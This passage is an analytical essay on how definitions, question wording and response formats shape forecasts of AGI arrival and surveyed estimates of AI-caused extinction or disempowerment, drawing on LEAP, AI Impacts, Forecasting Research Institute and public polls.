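Multiplying the experts' 50% conditional forecast for 2050 by 0.8 gives an overall probability of 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the experts' conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their unconditional median is about 2057. For superforecasters, a similar delay would give about 2054. These figures are rough because they treat the medians of separate answers as one person's beliefs. An expert who gave AGI less than a 50% chance before 2100 would have no median date this century.

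The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement puts the median of 2050 in the same heading as "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", which makes it easy to miss that the median is conditional. Lee's table describes LEAP's AGI as better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical work, but omits the requirement that it reach that standard in every desk occupation.

Forecasts remain very uncertain even within one panel using one definition. The experts' conditional forecast puts a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Across LEAP's early questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

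In the same LEAP round, panelists placed AI in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Experts gave an average probability of 24% to level 9, the level of agriculture, and 11% to level 10, the level of the rise of humans. That makes 35% for an impact at least as great as agriculture's, while the same arithmetic as before gives AGI only about a 22% chance by 2040. Part of this gap may exist because the 35% is an average and the 22% comes from medians. The XPT survey had the opposite order, with superforecasters thinking a 15% jump in growth much less likely than AGI. Either order makes sense, since AI might change the world without doing every desk job well, or do every desk job before growth reaches 15%. But a forecaster's "probability of transformative AI" depends on whether the question measures transformation by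 historical importance or by economic growth.

LEAP's panelists also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert on the panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for one model, twice the figure at the start of the survey. If progress continued, AI would soon exceed the panel's forecast. This is only weak evidence that the experts' AGI date is also too late, because software tasks are a small part of all desk work.

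### Judging a forecast by a later vote

All these questions need someone to decide whether AGI has arrived. For one question, the tournament's organisers gave that job to a single philosopher. Metaculus relies on published results, with a vote of three people as a last resort, and LEAP relies on a majority of its panel.

A panel vote lets the organisers reward accurate forecasts, and one eccentric member has less influence on a large panel. But nobody knows who will sit on an expert panel in 2050 or how strictly its members will apply a definition from 2026.

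The panel might recognise AGI late or declare it too early. Suppose a forecaster thinks the panel has an 80% chance of recognising AGI if it exists and a 5% chance of declaring it if it doesn't. If she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by some date, her forecast of the vote should be 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 28%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If she gives AGI only a 5% chance, her forecast of the vote should be about 9%, almost double her forecast for AGI itself. Forecasts of a vote are therefore most misleading for events that forecasters consider unlikely.

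### A share of the panel mistaken for a probability

In LEAP's first round in 2025, a question about the speed of AI progress caused a longer dispute. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as "best matching the general level of AI progress".

In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer. Even in the slow scenario, it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, but it rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. Household robots in the slow scenario can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Both scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not people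 use it.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that the slowest option already assumed a lot of progress. There was no option for stagnation, so panelists could have taken the slow scenario as the minimum to expect. The complaint about the options is reasonable, since people infer what is normal from the options they see. Bouchard also described the slow scenario as AGI or nearly AGI, which is harder to defend because the system in it rarely has a new idea and needs help with a dishwasher. Bouchard later pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect reliable household robots until mid-2032.

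Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" also covered any outcome below the slow scenario. He added that other survey questions covered a wider range, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The programming part of that scenario looks modest in hindsight. By May 2026, LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, whereas the slow scenario had AI completing "roughly half".

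Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed no sign of a strong framing effect. Panelists had given the slow scenario only 28% on average, so most of them apparently didn't find it wildly ambitious. Bouchard replied that a high figure could equally have been taken as proof that panelists had seen past the framing. If both high and low figures can be read as reassuring, the figure can't be evidence against a framing effect. Measuring the effect would require a second version of the question with a lower floor. Murphy said that LEAP was testing framing but gave no results.

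The report also wrongly said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when the experts had predicted that 23% of the *panel* would choose "rapid". To show the difference, Bouchard imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, because they will all know whether it has. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance has no obvious way to express that by predicting a percentage of volcanologists.

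Three invented panelists could all answer 23% for "rapid" and hold very different beliefs:

- Anna is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.
- Ben sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid. Otherwise, he expects nobody to.
- Carla expects 40% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% if it isn't. Her answer of 23% implies a 43% chance of rapid progress.

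Their probabilities of rapid progress are 0%, 23% and 43%. Ben's best answer also depends on how the organisers score him. If they penalise the square of his error, he should answer 23%, his average expectation. If they penalise the size of the error, he should answer 0%, the more likely result.

Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He called his mistake "decent evidence that the question is too confusing to be useful". Some panelists may have predicted a share of the votes and others a probability, and nobody can now separate their answers.

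Murphy initially defended the use of probabilities, arguing that a forecast of what a panel will say can stand in for a forecast of the event, and that a question with a checkable outcome lets the institute reward accuracy. He agreed at once to restore the words "best matching" when presenting the results. After further criticism from Bouchard and the blogger titotal, the institute changed the report. By 2 December 2025, it stated that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The new sentence is accurate, but it doesn't give the experts' own probability of rapid progress, which is probably what readers wanted. LEAP's later AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the *probability* that more than half of the panel will agree.

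### Polls that offer "already exists"

Most surveys about AGI ask when it will arrive. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers and also let them answer that it already had. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, gives the definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

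The median Cybernews respondent expects AGI in three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. That is about two decades earlier than LEAP's median, but the Cybernews definition is much easier to meet. It doesn't require a system to match people in every occupation, lets respondents decide what counts as a "wide range", and sets no cost limit. The same person could therefore answer "already exists" to Cybernews and 2050 to LEAP without contradiction.

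An answer of "already exists" is a judgement about whether today's systems fit a description rather than a forecast. The people who chose it may expect the same progress as those who answered "within two years". Cybernews ran the survey about a month after Huang declared that AGI had arrived, so the idea was in the news. Listing "already exists" as an option may also have made that view seem more respectable.

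Cybernews also asked about artificial superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts across many fields, and 5.9% of respondents said that it existed too. A few of them may have answered carelessly or used the term very loosely, and such respondents would also have inflated the 22.3% figure for AGI.

Of the respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought that it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% held both views. These views are consistent for someone who expects a breakthrough soon, but it would be odd to say that AGI already exists and still needs one. The published totals don't show whether any respondents said this.

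The Cybernews survey is good evidence that some researchers consider today's systems AGI under a loose definition, but its sample is too weak to estimate how many AI researchers do. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, so the true share could be from 14% to 30%. Nearly 44% of respondents were from Europe and 21% from North America. Playtech describes them as people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints that had not been peer reviewed, but doesn't explain how Cybernews found them or how many people declined to answer.

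## How wording changes estimates of risk

The response format changed AI researchers' dates for HLMI by 17 years and another group's median estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. According to a post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute put some questions from its 2022 tournament to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of the same event, and their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

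Both figures are for extinction from any cause. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million, which differ by a factor of 600,000.

### Percentages and odds

The follow-up survey replaced percentages with odds and also showed people ten examples of other probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Tiny chances are easier to write as odds, and the examples may have acted as anchors, since the median answer of 1 in 15 million is close to the odds for the newborn. The two changes together produced the drop, but this survey can't separate their effects. To do that, the institute would have to randomly assign respondents to four equal groups that answer in percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

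The lower answer is not obviously better. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs strike the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one by 2100 is about 1 in 1.3 million. Someone who believed the chance of extinction from all causes was 1 in 15 million would have to think that humanity had more than a 90% chance of surviving such an impact, and that nuclear war, pandemics and AI added no risk. Few of the graduates can have believed that. More likely, they thought extinction was possible but very improbable, and had no number in mind until they saw the form.

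Bouchard cited the factor of 750,000 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* as proof that wording can bias answers enormously. Murphy, again in a personal capacity, replied that this conflated two problems: framing is mainly about how a question is phrased, whereas the graduates' answers show how hard it is to measure low probabilities. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, because better phrasing won't help a person who can't tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million. It matters less for using the results, since the event was the same both times and at least one of the medians must be wrong by a huge factor.

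Grace doubts that AI researchers who answer "5%" mean something far smaller. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1. Many others answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were also clumsy attempts to express tiny chances. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't, although they should have had time to notice if 5% was far too high.

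The graduates are a counterexample to the first argument, since their median was 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on the other. The argument about people who had thought more is better, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to spend time thinking about it. Grace adds that she knows of only one study that found such an effect, and that nobody knows which form gives more reliable answers. Grace and colleagues expect quantitative training to protect AI researchers to some degree. That protection would have to be very strong, because even an effect a hundredth as large would turn a median of 5% into 1 in 150,000.

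### Three questions about extinction

The AI Impacts surveys ask for percentages, and they contain an experiment of their own. Each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three began "What probability do you put on", and went on to name a cause "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause, and one added a time limit:

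| Cause | Time limit | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

In both years, the question about control got a higher probability than the general question, although it should have got a lower one because it describes a narrower event. The general question covers extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI, but it also covers other ways AI could cause extinction, for example if terrorists used an obedient system to design a virus.

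The 2023 result is unlikely to be due to chance. That year, 1,321 people answered the general question and 661 answered the one about control, and the mean answers differed by 3.2 percentage points. That gap is about 2.7 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between samples like these. Chance alone would produce such a gap in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was larger, at 4.8 points, but the samples were much smaller, so chance alone could explain it.

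The medians exaggerate the difference between the control question and the general one. People like round numbers, so medians tend to be either 5% or 10%. In 2023, 51.4% of the 661 people asked about control answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean was only about a fifth higher than for the general question, and that figure describes the effect better than "twice as high".

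The same caution applies to the change over time. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the doubled median doesn't show that researchers became twice as worried. Across all three versions in 2024, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If half of the respondents again received the general version, the other two versions had a combined mean of about 18.1%, which doesn't show whether the question about control still drew the highest answers.

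Support theory could explain the reversal. "Future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a way AI could end humanity, while "inability to control" gives them one. Some respondents may also have misread the longer question, which puts "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" before any mention of extinction. A hurried reader could answer with the probability that people will be unable to control AI, which is presumably higher than the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Asking a new group about "extinction from any AI-related cause, including loss of control" would help separate the two explanations, because that wording mentions loss of control without inviting the misreading.

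Answers to the question with a time limit are consistent with answers to the general one, since extinction within 100 years can't be more likely than extinction at any time. The difference between the two means is small enough that it could be due to chance. Respondents may have ignored the limit, or they may have thought that nearly all the danger lay within those 100 years, which would be reasonable given that the pooled date for HLMI was 2047.

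These effects are small compared with the disagreement among researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for a typical model among the cheapest to 13% for one among the most expensive.

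The models' agreement is poor evidence about the risk. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls. The comparison with researchers is also inexact, because Kauk copied their question word for word but added descriptions of four possible causes of the disaster, with examples such as engineered pathogens and automated warfare. This list may have raised the models' estimates, as longer lists of diagnoses raised doctors' estimates in a study by Redelmeier and colleagues.

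### Extinction, disempowerment and smaller disasters

Newspapers often report the AI Impacts result as a "risk of extinction", but the questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For example, humanity might live comfortably while machines permanently made every important decision. Some respondents would consider this nearly as bad as extinction, while others might not count it because nobody had died.

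Grace says that the team included disempowerment because it wanted to cover every outcome that amounts to the end of humanity. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents commented on other outcomes and, in her experience, AI researchers tend to worry more about those. She also suspects that the two words bring different causes to mind. "Extinction" may make readers think of a virus, and "disempowerment" of a gradual handover of decisions. A survey could find extinction's share by asking for a separate probability for each outcome.

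The best evidence on how much the named harm matters comes from the institute's tournament, because the same forecasters judged two harms with the same deadline. Their median probabilities by 2100 were:

| Harm caused by AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |

Extinction would also kill a tenth of humanity, so the forecasters were right to rate the smaller harm as more likely. Experts gave it a 12% chance, four times their 3% for extinction, and superforecasters rated it between five and six times as likely as extinction. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either 3% or 12% as the experts' estimate of the chance of an AI disaster. The choice of forecasters made a slightly larger difference than the choice of harm, since the experts' estimate of extinction was eight times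 the superforecasters'.

Other studies use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophe. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if everyone carried on as usual, and five of them a more than 10% chance even with practical countermeasures.

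A million deaths is about one in every 8,000 people. The financial threshold is even lower, since Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. That low threshold explains how environmental harm, inequality and unemployment could be among the five risks that stayed above 10%, although few people expect any of them to wipe out humanity by 2030. Someone could agree with every figure in the study and still put the risk of extinction at zero.

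NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* shows how easily such figures run together. It first quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who sees a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. It then says that "not all estimates are that alarming", and reports that the experts in the Delphi study saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years. NDTV does state the lower threshold for harm, so a careful reader can see that the two figures describe different events. But the experts gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks, and the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe may be much higher. If each had a chance of exactly 10% and they were unrelated, the chance of at least one would be

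$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

If all 18 catastrophes could only happen together, the chance of any happening would be 10%. The actual chance is presumably somewhere in between, because people who fail to prevent one kind of AI disaster are more likely to fail to prevent others.

### Deadlines and conditions

Published estimates by individuals are even harder to compare, because each person chooses the event, the deadline and the assumptions. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% "within the next decade". The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary at the top says "this decade".

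"The next decade" ran to September 2036, while "this decade" ends in 2030. A 10% risk is about 1% a year over ten years, but about 2.4% a year over a little more than four. The phrase "this decade" may have come from Coxon, who said in the same article that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but gave no probability.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate and two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These estimates of 10%, 50% and 70% can't be ranked on one scale of pessimism because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. If Williams saw an even chance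 of regulation or a slowdown, and a risk of 10% in that case, his overall estimate would be 40% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%). Hubinger and Irving could agree with each other if both thought that most of the danger would come after 2036.

Irving's figure may also be ambiguous in another way. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with him and other researchers, says that he compared the risk to a coin toss. He may have meant exactly 50%, but Fischhoff and De Bruin found in surveys that people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. It would help if interviewers asked whether 40% or 60% would have been just as good an answer.

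### Risk given AGI

Many questions ask how dangerous AGI will be if somebody builds it. The answer depends on the definition of AGI, even for a forecaster whose expectations about the world never change. Let $H$ be the harm and $A$ the arrival of AGI, both before 2100. The total risk has two parts:

$$P(H) = P(A)\,P(H \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(H \mid \text{not } A)$$

The total risk of an AI catastrophe includes futures with AGI and futures in which AI causes one without ever meeting the definition of AGI. Suppose a forecaster puts this total at 6%. Under a loose definition, such as matching most office workers, she gives AGI an 80% chance, and she thinks weaker systems are harmless. All 6 points of risk then fall in futures with AGI, so the risk given AGI is 6/80, or 7.5%.

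Under a strict definition that also requires every physical task, she gives AGI a 30% chance. The risk given AGI can now be as high as 6/30, or 20%, but only if every catastrophe happens in a future where machines reach the strict standard. The system that causes the catastrophe may fall short of it. A program that can do office work but not plumbing might still design a virus, and after the catastrophe nobody might be left to build anything better. Such a future counts as one without AGI under the strict definition. The result depends on how she divides the 6 points:

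| Points of risk in futures with strict AGI | Points of risk in futures with loose AGI only | Risk given loose AGI | Risk given strict AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5% | 3.3% |

A stricter definition can make AGI look more or less dangerous. If one forecaster published only "20% given AGI" and another published only "7.5% given AGI", readers would probably think the first was more pessimistic, although the two might differ only in how they define AGI. Conversely, the same conditional estimate can imply different total risks. Someone who says "10% if we build AGI" has a total risk of 8% if AGI has an 80% chance, and of 3% plus the risk from weaker systems if it has a 30% chance.

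The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked nearly all respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, for the general question about extinction or disempowerment, which assumed nothing about HLMI. If AI is more dangerous in futures with HLMI than in futures without it, the risk given HLMI should instead be higher than the total risk.

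A few respondents may have expected weaker AI to be the main danger, as in the last row of the table, but most probably did not. The response format is a more likely cause. Respondents to the HLMI question had to divide 100% among extinction and four other outcomes, while the direct question named one outcome and let them write any number. Partition dependence would pull the answers in the same directions, because someone with no idea would start from 20% for each of five outcomes but from 50% for a yes-or-no question.

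The contradiction appears only in the means. Both medians were 5%, so the format seems to have mattered most to people with high estimates. Grace and colleagues call the results "mostly consistent", which is fair for the medians. But anyone who uses the means, for example to calculate the expected loss from AI, would get a risk almost twice as high from one question as from the other.

### "Somewhat likely"

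Polls of the public often ask people to choose a phrase rather than give a probability. In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% chose "somewhat likely" or "very likely". SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) treats it as a puzzle that so many people say this and still use AI at work.

The word "likely" may explain part of the puzzle. The college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI before 2100, and hardly anyone would call a 2% chance of rain likely. The graduates answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, while YouGov asked about destruction rather than extinction, set no deadline, and sampled adults of every level of education. But these differences would need a very large effect to turn a median of 2% into a majority who think the event more likely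 than not.

Many people probably use "somewhat likely" to mean that they can't rule something out. A passenger who sees a 5% chance that the plane will crash might well call a crash "somewhat likely", because 5% is very high for a plane. Survey designers can reduce this ambiguity by printing numbers beside the words. Grace and colleagues did this when they asked researchers about the traits of future AI systems, defining "unlikely" as 10–40% and "even chance" as 40–60%. Someone who gave AI a 15% chance of destroying humanity would have to tick "unlikely" on this scale, but would be among the pessimists in a survey that asked for a number.

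The word "concerned" is even vaguer. Grace and colleagues point out that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. A person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone can reasonably be extremely concerned. NDTV reports that more than half of Americans in a 2024 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, were concerned about existential threats from AI, but that figure doesn't measure how likely they thought those threats were.

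Far fewer people mention AI without a prompt. When the same organisation asked people to name threats in their own words, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI, according to Rethink Priorities, a research group. An open question shows which risks people think of unprompted, and it keeps them from picking a danger they first heard of from a list. However, it misses people who consider AI quite dangerous but think of war and climate change first.

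The gap between prompted and unprompted answers is also relevant to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes how the AI Impacts surveys frame their questions about extinction. Asking about extinction does imply that someone takes the possibility seriously, and this may raise the answers. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could name anything.

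This doesn't show that the AI Impacts figures are too high, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. In 2024, 83% of AI Impacts respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for AI with badly chosen goals. A survey could test the objection by asking some researchers about extinction alone and others about a long list of outcomes, most of them harmless, with extinction somewhere in the middle. The question about HLMI comes closest to this design, and its mean was indeed lower.

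### Names for the technology

The name of a technology can also change people's attitudes to it. In two experiments with about a thousand laypeople, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described systems that make decisions about people and varied the name, using terms such as "algorithms", "artificial intelligence" and "computer programs". The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. This is a framing effect in the strict sense because the systems were the same under every name.

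This is only indirect evidence about estimates of extinction risk. People who read that "AI" sorts job applications can picture a definite system, whatever it is called, but people who read that "AI" might destroy humanity have to imagine the system, and may think of a chatbot, a swarm of military drones or a machine far cleverer than any person. The word "superintelligence" would rule out the chatbot. If a poll found more fear of superintelligence than of AI, the difference could reflect the sound of the word or a sensible belief that more capable machines are more dangerous. Pollsters could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same description of the machine and changing only its name.

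Small changes of wording do not always affect answers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested two definitions of AI safety research that differed only in whether the list of examples included reducing bias. They asked researchers how much society should prioritise such research, using rough options such as "more" or "less" than now, which most could choose between without inventing a number. AI researchers often disagree about bias and about extinction, so the extra example might have attracted some and put off others. Among 1,329 respondents, however, the average answers to the two versions were almost the same (Cohen's *d* = −0.03).
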